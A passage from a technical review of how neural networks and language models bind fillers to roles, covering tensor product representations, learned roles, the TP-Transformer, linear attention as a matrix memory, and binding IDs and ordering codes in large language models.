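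The roles seem to follow the order in which the decoder must produce the digits. When the network copies a sequence, a digit's place in the output depends on its position from the left, and when the network reverses a sequence, it depends on the position from the right. Interleaving depends on both positions because it takes digits alternately from the two ends. For example, the third digit comes out second in a sequence of three but fourth in a sequence of four. Sorting makes the original order irrelevant, and on that task the bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn structured codes only when their task requires them.

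They also combined different encoders and decoders, including tree-shaped ones that process digits in the order given by the tree. The decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. For copying, a one-directional encoder with a tree decoder gave 88% with tree roles and 9% with bidirectional roles. A tree encoder with a one-directional decoder gave 53% with tree roles and 87% with bidirectional roles.

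The method failed on most networks with a bidirectional decoder, which combined a left-to-right pass with a right-to-left pass. When the encoder was also bidirectional, no scheme exceeded 18% for copying. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this network might use roles they had not tried or a different kind of code. It might also lack a reliable way to store order, since it copied only 83% of sequences correctly. But that cannot explain all the failures, because a network with a one-directional encoder and a bidirectional decoder copied 95% correctly, and the best schemes still reached only 40%. That network must have stored the order in some other form, perhaps a nonlinear code like those researchers later found in other recurrent networks.

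### How much the fit proves

McCoy and colleagues varied parts of the tensor product encoder to see which mattered, testing it on the network that reversed sequences. Accuracy rose as they lengthened the role vectors to six entries, then levelled off. Six is the shortest length at which the six right-to-left roles can be linearly independent, as exact unbinding requires. Without the final linear layer, accuracy never exceeded 0.1%, which is unsurprising because even a network that uses tensor products need not keep each entry of the product on a separate unit.

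The linear layer also makes the test easier to pass. In the main experiments, filler and role vectors had 20 entries, enough for the ten digit vectors to be linearly independent and for the six position vectors to be as well, so W could fit even atomic pair coding. For the one-directional schemes, high accuracy shows that the target's code is close to a sum of one vector per pair, but not that the vectors for different pairs share parts.

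The trials with short filler vectors provide better evidence that a digit's codes in different positions have parts in common. If digit vectors have only three entries, most of them must be weighted sums of a few others, and these sums must be the same in every position. McCoy and colleagues still obtained 82% accuracy with such vectors. This would be hard to explain if the target network's code for 7 in one position were unrelated to its code for 7 in another.

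In an appendix, they replaced the outer product with two of the operations used in vector symbolic architectures. These are the substitution accuracies for the reversing network, again in percent:

| Binding operation | Vector length | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | 20 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | 20 | 61.7 | 38.6 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
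| Outer product | 60 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | 60 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4 | 6.6 |

With vectors of length 20, convolution failed and entry-by-entry multiplication did much worse than the outer product. However, these two operations produce only 20 numbers, while the outer product produces 400, and a linear layer can't spread 20 numbers over all 60 dimensions of the target's vectors. With vectors of length 60, entry-by-entry multiplication did as well as the outer product, using about 4,600 parameters instead of 217,000.

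Convolution at length 60 worked with right-to-left roles but not with bidirectional ones. The failure must come from training, because the bidirectional roles could have reached the same 96.4% by reproducing the right-to-left ones. These results therefore do not show which binding operation the target network uses. Nor does a good fit with the outer product, because the linear map W can turn an outer product into the result of any bilinear binding operation.

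### Sentence encoders and bags of words

After their work on digits, McCoy and colleagues analysed four English sentence encoders, networks from 2013 to 2017 that turn a sentence into a single vector for use in other tasks. InferSent and SPINN had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The Stanford sentiment model had learned to rate film reviews, and Skip-thought had learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one. SPINN and the sentiment model combined words in the order given by a grammatical tree.

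Here, a simple classifier took the place of the decoder. McCoy and colleagues trained it on an encoder's own vectors, froze it and counted how often it gave the same answer for the tensor product encoder's vectors. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would agree about 33% of the time:

| Sentence encoder | Agreement with bag-of-words roles | Best agreement with other roles |
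|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 71% | 77% (several schemes) |
| SPINN | 58% | 76% (tree) |
| Stanford sentiment model | 49% | 67% (tree) |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% (left-to-right and right-to-left) |

On three other tasks, covering sentiment, paraphrase and similarity of meaning, the bag of words did about as well as the other schemes, although it had scored almost zero on copying and reversing digits. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the sentence vectors were bags of words with partial information about structure. Tree roles did add 18 percentage points for SPINN and the sentiment model, but those networks used a tree to process sentences. Skip-thought's results were close to chance under every scheme, so they don't favor a bag of words over structure.

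In a second test, McCoy and colleagues used arithmetic on sentence vectors. If roles are positions from the left, then "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because each difference leaves only "now" in third position. With positions from the right, the other words do not cancel, because adding "now" changes their roles. The researchers built sets of such equations for the different role schemes. In all four encoders, the equations for bag-of-words roles had the largest errors on average, so the vectors contained at least some information about word order.

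The weak structure probably resulted from the training. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues had achieved high accuracy on the same kind of inference task with a model that ignored word order, so a sentence encoder could do well without recording much structure, as the sorting networks had. But McCoy and colleagues supported this explanation only by analogy with the digit networks. They did not train a sentence encoder on a task that depended more on structure.

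Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, tested whether networks could bind words they had never encountered. They gave networks short stories about a coffee shop and asked questions such as who the poet was. The name could be a new random vector, so the network could not have learned anything about it in advance. Two networks with additional memory, one with an external store and the other with rapidly changing connections, succeeded if their training examples were varied enough. Other recurrent networks did not. Networks that handle familiar fillers well may therefore still lack a general ability to bind.

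### Learned roles and constituent surgery

The fit to sentence encoders may also have been poor because McCoy and colleagues had chosen the wrong roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROLE, a system that learns the roles instead of requiring researchers to choose them. An additional recurrent network reads the input and gives each symbol a weighted mixture of up to 50 learned role vectors. Training minimises the same squared error as before, plus a penalty that favours one role per symbol and no more than one symbol per role.

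The target network was a GRU trained on SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands that Lake and Baroni had introduced in 2018. The correct output for "jump opposite left", for example, is two left turns and a jump. The network encoded each command as a single vector of 100 numbers and produced the whole output correctly for 98.5% of the test commands. Substitution accuracy was 94.8% with the learned roles, 44% with neighbour roles, and at most 11% with any other ready-made scheme. The mixtures of roles were not essential, since accuracy was still 92.4% when Soulos and colleagues kept only the strongest role for each symbol and trained a new tensor product encoder with these labels.

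ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules by hand that reproduced its role assignments for 98.7% of the commands. Role 30 always goes to the word "and", while role 17 occurs only in commands with "after". The decoder could use these roles to determine the order of the actions, because "after", unlike "and", reverses the order of the two parts. Many other roles mark positions within a part. Role 8, for instance, goes to the last word before "after", which is where "twice" or "thrice" would be.

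Letting a network choose the roles makes the hypothesis more flexible. ROLE reads the entire command before it assigns a role, so a role may contain information about the surrounding words. In an extreme case, each word in each context could have its own role, and the tensor product would explain nothing. There are only 47 rules for commands containing 151,688 words in total, which is reassuring. But a role that occurs only with "and" forms an indivisible unit with that word. Soulos and colleagues suggested that such a convoluted set of roles might explain why networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands that differ systematically from their training examples, but left this idea for future work.

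Substitution replaces the whole vector at once, so it does not show that each pair has its own effect on the output. Soulos and colleagues tested this by constituent surgery, which changes one part of the target network's own vector E:

E′ = E − W(f_old ⊗ r_old) + W(f_new ⊗ r_new)

The constant b does not appear because it is the same before and after the change. If the new word alters the roles of other words, the surgery must replace those pairs too. Under the 47 rules, "jump opposite left" has "opposite" in role 2 and "left" in role 26, whereas "jump around left" has "around" in role 3 and "left" in role 22. To turn the first command into the second, the surgery subtracts the first two pairs, adds the last two, and leaves the pair for "jump" unchanged. If the decoder uses these pairs, its output should change from two left turns and a jump to alternating left turns and jumps.

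Soulos and colleagues found that the decoder's output matched the predicted change with high accuracy, even after a long series of replacements in the same vector. In one example, they made five changes in a row, such as "run" to "look" and "twice" to "thrice", and the output was correct after each. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across three runs. They exchanged only words of the same grammatical type and never replaced "and" or "after", because these words affect too many other roles.

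A probe can find information that the network never uses. The surgery gave stronger evidence because it tested whether the proposed structure affects the network's behaviour, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had required, though only for a small network and an artificial language with strict rules.

Learned roles made less difference with the sentence encoders. Compared with a bag of words, ROLE reduced the squared error by about 40% for the sentiment model, 21% for SPINN and 7% for InferSent, but increased it by 5% for Skip-thought. Soulos and colleagues concluded that they still had no evidence of compositional structure in these sentence vectors. This made it less likely that McCoy and colleagues had overlooked the right roles, though ROLE may have missed them too.

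### A first look at BERT

By 2019, transformers were replacing recurrent networks in language processing. *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) applied the tensor product encoder to BERT, a transformer introduced by Google in 2018. BERT has no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector for a marker that BERT adds to its input. Roles based on each word's position in a syntax tree fitted this vector better than left-to-right, right-to-left and the other roles they tried. They concluded that BERT combines words in a way that resembles the trees of traditional grammar.

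The comparison shows which proposed roles fit best, but a better fit alone does not show that BERT uses a tree to process the sentence. The marker's vector is also only one of many, and the others may contain information about structure. Soulos and colleagues left transformers out of their study because ROLE needed a single vector for each input. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to large language models.

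## Binding built into networks, and binding read into attention, 2018-2025

The early tests looked for role-filler codes in networks not designed to use them. Other researchers built Smolensky's outer product into a network and let training choose only the vectors. Because they knew the binding operation, they could test whether a network with it learns better than one without it. This work also highlighted a close relationship between unbinding and attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer.

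### A recurrent network with a tensor for its memory

Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, trained a network to produce role and filler vectors from sentences. The network reads a story one sentence at a time. Small networks within it turn each sentence into vectors for an entity, a relation and a second entity, and the network stores their outer product in its memory, a three-dimensional array. After "Mary went to the kitchen", the memory might contain Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network multiplies the array by a vector for Mary and then by a vector for the relation, which leaves the vector for the kitchen plus any crosstalk. Hamid Palangi and colleagues had already trained a question-answering network that used products of two vectors.

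If Mary was in the office before, adding the new product would leave her in two places. The network therefore retrieves whatever the memory holds for Mary and is-at, subtracts its product and adds the new one:

F_new = F − Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ office + Mary ⊗ is-at ⊗ kitchen

The network can also keep the old location under a second relation, which might mean "was at", and store the new fact in reverse under a third, so that looking up the kitchen returns Mary. When answering a question, it can use the result of one lookup as the entity for the next, up to three times. If Mary is carrying the milk, it could find the milk's location by looking up the milk to get Mary, then looking up Mary to get the kitchen.

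Schlag and Schmidhuber tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. When they trained one network on all the tasks, its average error over ten runs was 1.3%. The best earlier result was 6.4%, from a version of the differentiable neural computer, a recurrent network with a separate memory. They concede that this comparison is inconclusive, because their network received whole sentences and the other had to read word by word. When they trained a separate network for each task, the best runs had an average error of 0.17%, slightly lower than the 0.5% for an earlier design. An LSTM had an average error of 36.4%.

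Schlag and Schmidhuber also ran an experiment closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, in which they added five new names to the stories of eight tasks. One name occurred in the training stories for all eight tasks, and the others in six, four, two and one. The network was highly accurate even on combinations of name and task it had never seen, and it did better than the earlier network they compared it with. In one task, the learned vectors for the first entity fell into four almost orthogonal groups, one for each entity. The vectors for the second entity were less clearly separated, with the kitchen and the bathroom in one group and the garden and the hallway in another. The network learned something close to separate symbols where the task favoured them, but using the outer product did not guarantee this.

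### Role vectors in a transformer

A transformer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token in view. The softmax function converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. The network then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. The layer multiplies each head's result by an output matrix and adds the product to the token's vector.

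In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) added a role vector to attention's query, key and value. The network computes the role, like the query, from the token it is updating. They treated the weighted sum of values as a filler and multiplied it by the role entry by entry. This is Gayler's compressed form of the outer product, and it keeps the result the same size as the filler. With eight heads, each layer of this TP-Transformer adds eight bindings to every token's vector.

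They argued that stacked attention layers have a binding problem. Suppose that one layer adds Mb to the vector a and Md to the vector c, where M is a learned matrix. If a later head adds the two results, it gets a + c + M(b + d), the same total as if a had received d and c had received b. Multiplying the incoming terms by different roles makes the two totals different. But a standard transformer also has a nonlinear feed-forward network after each attention layer, which can prevent the confusion too, so a complete transformer may not share this weakness of attention alone.

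The test was the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of problem, such as finding a derivative or multiplying two decimals, with two million training examples for each. The network reads and writes single characters, and an answer counts only if every character is correct. The interpolation problems resemble the training examples, while the extrapolation problems go beyond them in some respect, such as size:

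| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, as first published | 30 million | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Transformer, retrained by Schlag and colleagues | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

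The TP-Transformer set a new record, but more than half of its improvement over the published transformer came from changes that also helped the standard design. At nearly equal size, role vectors raised the interpolation score by one percentage point and lowered the extrapolation score by more than one. With only one figure for each model, it is hard to know whether such differences exceed the variation between training runs. The smallest TP-Transformer is better evidence for the method, since it roughly matched the retrained transformer with about a third fewer weights.

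The learned roles reflected the structure of the problems. Schlag and colleagues collected the role vectors from one head on 128 arithmetic problems and sorted them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the clusters for the second fraction were reversed, so digits in its denominator were grouped with numerators. This is correct because dividing by 2/3 is the same as multiplying by 3/2.

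There is little later evidence on whether the gains lasted. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports about 83% accuracy for a TP-Transformer and 61% for a standard transformer on mixed arithmetic. But the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the standard one for 700,000, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of role vectors from that of longer training. Work on explicit tensor products continued, as in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024), but the standard transformer remained the usual design for large language models. Built-in binding works, and in 2018 it helped on tasks made up of entities and relations, but nobody has shown that it gives a lasting advantage over an ordinary transformer with the same size and training.

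### Linear attention as a tensor product memory

Without the softmax, attention is exactly a form of unbinding. The output for a query q is the sum of the values vᵢ, each weighted by the dot product of its key kᵢ with the query:

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

The matrix in brackets is a tensor product representation, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Multiplying it by the query is the same operation as Smolensky's T u = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u).

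Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, used this identity to analyse linear transformers, a faster variant in which the weight of each value is φ(kᵢ) · φ(q). Here φ is a function that turns keys and queries into vectors without negative entries. The network stores

W = Σ vᵢ ⊗ φ(kᵢ)

and reads it by computing Wφ(q), usually divided by the sum of all the weights. Each new token adds one outer product to W, and the network can then discard the token's key and value. The memory therefore stays the same size however long the text is. Apart from the division, this is also how Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s worked. In these, one network learned to change the weights of another by adding outer products.

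To read from the earlier code for "cats chase dogs" with linear attention, let the values be "cats" [1, 2] and "dogs" [3, −1], with the keys [1, 0] and [1, 1], and suppose that φ leaves these keys unchanged. W then has the rows [4, 3] and [1, −1]. The query [1, 0] gives [4, 1], and dividing by the sum of the weights, 2, gives [2, 0.5], halfway between "cats" and "dogs". The unbinding vector [1, −1] would return "cats" alone, but φ cannot produce its negative entry. When queries and keys have no negative entries, a query gives a key zero weight only if the two are never positive in the same position. Smolensky's condition for exact recovery, linearly independent roles, is therefore not enough for linear attention.

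The number of mutually orthogonal keys cannot exceed the number of entries in φ(k), so a text with more keys than that must produce some crosstalk. Schlag and colleagues tested this by giving networks lists of random key-value pairs and then asking for the value of one key. When φ(k) had 64 entries, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. They also designed versions of φ that lengthen the vectors to 128, 256 and 384 entries and make keys overlap less. With these versions, errors began when the number of pairs was close to the number of entries.

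### What the softmax changes

The softmax uses the weight e^(k·q) instead of φ(k) · φ(q). This exponential equals 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + ..., and (k·q)² is the dot product of k ⊗ k with q ⊗ q. Writing softmax attention as a matrix memory would therefore require φ(k) to contain k, k ⊗ k, k ⊗ k ⊗ k and so on without end. No finite matrix can hold all these terms, so a standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token separately, and its memory grows with the text.

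In return, softmax attention can use many more keys than each key has entries. For example, twelve keys of length 1 with two entries each can be arranged like the hours on a clock. At most two of these keys are linearly independent, so no matrix memory of the form Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ could return twelve arbitrary values separately. But with softmax attention, if the query is 50 times one of the keys, its dot product is 50 with that key and about 43.3 with each neighbour. The softmax turns this difference into a weight ratio of about 800 to 1, so the right value gets more than 99% of the weight. Longer keys allow far more of them to be told apart. In Schlag and colleagues' experiment, softmax attention with 64-entry keys did better than every linear version, although its training no longer converged fully with more than 500 keys.

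A linear transformer cannot keep everything, so it needs a way to replace old information. Schlag and colleagues gave it one similar to the subtraction in the 2018 network. Before storing a value v under a key k, the network retrieves the current value v̄ = Wφ(k) and adds only part of the difference:

W_new = W + β (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

For each token, the network computes β, a number between 0 and 1, which it uses in the delta rule, an error-correction method that Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. In a test where keys repeatedly received new values, the delta rule worked better than the alternatives, while simple addition failed.

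The delta rule also helped with ordinary text. Schlag and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. In their smaller models, it was 38.3 for a linear transformer with simple addition, 35.5 with the delta rule and 34.1 for a standard transformer. When somewhat larger models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next without clearing it, perplexity was 29.4 with the delta rule but exceeded 260 with simple addition. Frady and colleagues' theory would predict this result, because simple addition never erases anything from memory.

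### Reading a binding and holding one

The likeness between attention and unbinding does not show whether a single token's vector contains superposed role-filler pairs. A linear transformer superposes the pairs in the matrix W, while a standard transformer keeps them separate in a list, with each key next to its own value. In both, a head outputs a mixture of values, and the keys only determine the proportions.

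Suppose "cats" and "dogs" are values, with one key for the subject and another for the object. A head that gives both keys equal weight returns [2, 0.5] for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The head has selected its values by role, but its output does not show which value had which role. This information is available only if the values already contained it or a later step adds it.

The output matrices of attention heads can bind words to their roles. Suppose "cats" is [1, 2] and "dogs" is [3, −1], and one head retrieves the subject while another retrieves the object. If the first head's output matrix leaves its value unchanged and the second's has the rows [0, 1] and [−1, 0], "cats chase dogs" adds [1, 2] + [−1, −3] = [0, −1] to the token's vector, while "dogs chase cats" adds [3, −1] + [2, −1] = [5, −2]. This is the matrix binding that Gallant and Okaywe proposed, with one role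 for each head. A standard transformer can therefore write superposed bindings into a single vector without the extra role vectors of the TP-Transformer. Whether a trained one does so depends on what its heads retrieve and how later layers use the result.

In *Attention as Binding*, a review that first appeared in December 2025, Dhayalkar (2026) treats the two questions as one. The review describes attention as a soft version of a vector symbolic architecture, in which queries and keys define roles, values are fillers, and the softmax weights approximately unbind them. This agrees with the attention formulas. But Dhayalkar adds that each attention output corresponds to one or more bound pairs, which the transformer superposes by adding the outputs of successive layers. This does not follow, because a head can return a value without any trace of its role.

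Dhayalkar specifies when the analogy should work best. The keys should be nearly orthogonal, each query should give most of its weight to a few keys, and normalisation should keep the vectors on a consistent scale. When these conditions fail, fillers interfere with one another, and Dhayalkar suggests that this is why language models sometimes confuse variables or give inconsistent answers to related questions. The explanation is plausible, but other training failures could produce the same mistakes. Supporting it would require showing that models make more of these mistakes when their keys overlap more. The review synthesises earlier work and proposes ways to measure how closely a layer resembles a vector symbolic architecture.

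### Evidence from the weights of GPT-2

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for such mechanisms in a trained model, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They proposed that its layers communicate by adding nearly orthogonal vectors to each token's vector and later detecting them. They use "binding" to mean multiplication by a matrix. In their interpretation, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values unbind information, and the output matrix binds it again.

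They first found that the model's word vectors and weight matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors. Their account requires this, but the finding does little to confirm it, because long random vectors are also nearly orthogonal. A network with random weights would usually give the same result.

In their second test, Knittel and colleagues examined the feed-forward networks, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector. If a neuron detects certain words, its weights should resemble the sum of their word vectors. They searched for the sums that best matched each neuron's weights and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. The similarity was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of the neurons in the first layer. One neuron's weights had a similarity of 0.63 to the summed vectors for "remarked",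 "commented", "complained", "said" and similar words, and another's had a similarity of 0.69 to the sum for a list of first names. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include vectors written by earlier layers, 30% to 50% of neurons reached 0.3.

These similarities are less impressive than they look because the search had so many vectors to choose from. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word vectors of 768 entries each. If the target and the 50,000 vectors were all random, the sum of the five best matches would have a similarity of about 0.3 to the target, and the sum of the best forty about 0.6. Knittel and colleagues restricted the candidates for each neuron, so these are not the exact chance levels for their search, but they report no comparison with random weights. Better evidence is that many of the selected words belong together, as first names do, which chance would not explain. For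 one neuron in the second layer, just two vectors from the first layer gave a similarity of 0.91, which is also far beyond chance.

Knittel and colleagues also intervened in the model by setting to zero a neuron whose output resembled the vector for "to". The model's score for "to" then fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". This supports the idea that GPT-2 adds up vectors for separate features and reads them later. The evidence for role-filler binding is much weaker. Their definition makes binding almost inevitable, because every layer of a transformer multiplies by matrices, and they did not test whether the vector for "cats" as subject differs in a regular way from the one for "cats" as object. They describe their findings as preliminary.

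### A transformer programmed by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program and converted it into the weights of a transformer. The task was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from an example in its prompt. Given an example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the model should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It should also do this with meaningless symbols, where knowledge of English cannot help.

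Each token in their network has a set of variables, such as its symbol, its position and the part of the template it belongs to. The variables are roles and their values are fillers. In the version they ran, each variable has its own block of units, and a single active unit in that block represents its value, so the token's vector is a purely local tensor product representation. They also showed that the same design works with distributed vectors if the vectors are orthonormal.

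Each layer carries out one if-then rule. The query and key test the condition, for example that an earlier token has the same symbol as the current one, and the value vector contains the new settings for the current token's variables. Unlike ordinary attention, the layer selects a single token that matches exactly. After each step, another operation leaves each variable with at most one value, much as a clean-up memory would. The network uses 29 such rules to infer the template from the example and fill it with the new symbols. Dolan and Smolensky had built a network for if-then rules in the 1980s, but not from transformer components.

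The network correctly completed nine sample prompts and the first 1,000 examples in each of four larger test sets. Ordinary networks had struggled with three of these sets, which differed systematically from the networks' training data. The program cannot handle a template in which the same symbol plays different parts on one side, so the researchers had to use several different signs for brackets and division in a rule about fractions. They also proved that their programming language can express any computation.

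This transformer both matches roles through attention and holds superposed bindings in each token's vector. Unlike a standard transformer, it has no feed-forward networks, and it passes the entire final vector of one token on to the next, where a language model passes on only the chosen word. Smolensky and colleagues state that their results concern what such networks can compute, not what they learn. They also suggest combining fixed symbolic operations with a learned network that decides when to use them. They say this approach has already proved very effective in the Differentiable Tree Machine, which Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

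If a trained model solves the task in a way similar to the program, part of each token's vector should match a tensor product representation of the variables and their values. The rest of the vector may store much else. The method that McCoy and colleagues had developed for recurrent networks could test for the predicted match, and replacing a single variable-value pair should change the output accordingly. Smolensky and colleagues left these tests to future work, and McCoy and colleagues later examined the hidden states of large language models directly.

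## Rival accounts of binding in trained networks, 2023-2026

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups examined trained networks and reported codes that do not obviously involve multiplication. Some language models seemed to bind two words by adding a similar marker to both. Some small recurrent networks distinguished positions by the size of the numbers they stored.

A survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), asks how networks combine vectors for single features into codes for relations. For a filler f in a role r, the candidates include:

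| Mechanism | Code for one pair | Effect of adding several pairs into one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic pair coding | An unrelated vector for each pair | Keeps the pairing |
| Tensor product, or a compressed form | W(f ⊗ r) | Keeps the pairing |
| Matrix binding | M f, with a different matrix M for each role | Keeps the pairing |
| Added marker | f + r | Loses the pairing |
| Magnitude | s f, with a different number s for each role | Can keep the pairing, but a linear probe may be unable to read it |

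A transformer can also leave each pair in a different token's vector, in which case it never has to add them together.

### Markers shared by two words

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model has to associate Thailand with Bob. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does this by giving each pair a marker called a binding ID. On this account, the vectors for "Alice" and "France" contain one ID, the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand" contain another, and the model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country that shares his ID.

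They first tested this by swapping vectors between passages. For example, a second passage might place Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan. They ran LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, on both passages and replaced the vectors for "France" in every layer with those for "Italy", leaving the other tokens' vectors unchanged. Both countries come first in their passages, so they should have the same marker, and Alice should now live in Rome. The model's answers about Alice changed as predicted, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced the vectors for "Alice" with those for "Carol", the model placed Carol in Rome and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

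Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model pairs names with countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA applies position information during attention, so they could move a token without changing its vector. Exchanging the positions of the two names hardly changed the answers. Exchanging the positions of the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favours countries that come later, whoever the question is about.

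Their main experiment tested whether the marker is simply added. If it is, the vector for attribute a in pair k is

f(a) + b(k)

where b(k) is the marker. One can then estimate b(2) − b(1) by averaging the vectors for many second countries and subtracting the average for first countries, because the countries themselves cancel out. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the two markers, and did the same for names. These are the percentages of answers that agreed with the original passage, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers:

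| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' markers | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the names' markers | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97-98 | 100 |

With only two possible answers, an accuracy near zero means that the model switched the countries. Exchanging both sets of markers restored the original pairing, as the hypothesis predicts. The markers also seem to form a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt made new markers from weighted sums of the old ones, and these worked as long as the two markers in a passage were far enough apart in that space.

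Markers from one kind of passage often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the markers from passages about three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding markers from passages about people and their favourite fruit raised accuracy to 80%, and markers from passages about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the original markers. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such markers, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

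These results show that adding a single vector can change a pairing, but the model itself could still encode pairings as products. Names have a lot in common, so the vector for a name can be written as m + d, where m is shared by all names and d is specific to one. Multiplying by a marker r gives m ⊗ r + d ⊗ r. The first term is the same for every name, so averaging over many passages would isolate it and make the marker look additive. The transfer between tasks counts somewhat against this explanation, since colours and shapes have less in common with names and countries than names have with each other. A better test would compare the marker's effect on individual words.

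Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the model did not use markers. They gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They then replaced vectors from this passage with vectors from one where the letters were swapped. Replacing only those for the end of the word "Negative" and the following space was almost enough to switch the answers, although those two tokens were identical in both passages. The vectors must therefore have contained information about the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

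### The order of mention

The markers alone do not explain what distinguishes the first pair from the second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it is largely the order in which the text mentions them. Their passages put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors for the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention.

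Moving the vector for Box Z one step in this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and moving it two steps made it answer "map". Across many passages, the number of steps roughly determined which object became more likely, but not exactly. In one example, moving one to six steps gave the second, third, third, fifth, sixth and seventh objects.

This direction does not simply record distance from the start of the text. Dai and colleagues put phrases such as "I see that" in front of the list, which moves every word later but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The length of the phrase barely correlated with a vector's place along the direction.

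The direction also does not record whether a box contains anything. When the text said only that an apple was in one place and Box E in another, the first object and the first box still had matching values. Dai and colleagues concluded that the direction mainly encodes order, which the model can use to bind a box to its object. In tensor product terms, the role would be "first pair" or "second pair". *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) still describes binding IDs and this ordering code as the core of how models track entities in a text.

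### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Order works less well when the list is long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an entity. Their method can be illustrated with two short passages:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

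Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector for the last token of the alternative passage, from a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the run on the original passage. Under the positional mechanism, the vector contains Ann's place in the list, which is second, so the model should now answer "jam". Under the lexical mechanism, the vector contains the name "Ann", so the answer should be "ale". Under what they call the reflexive mechanism, the model has already found a pointer to the word "pie" and will answer "pie" wherever that word stands in the list. If the vector has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

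In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented position only roughly. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and the model's reliance on each depended on the answer's place within its group.

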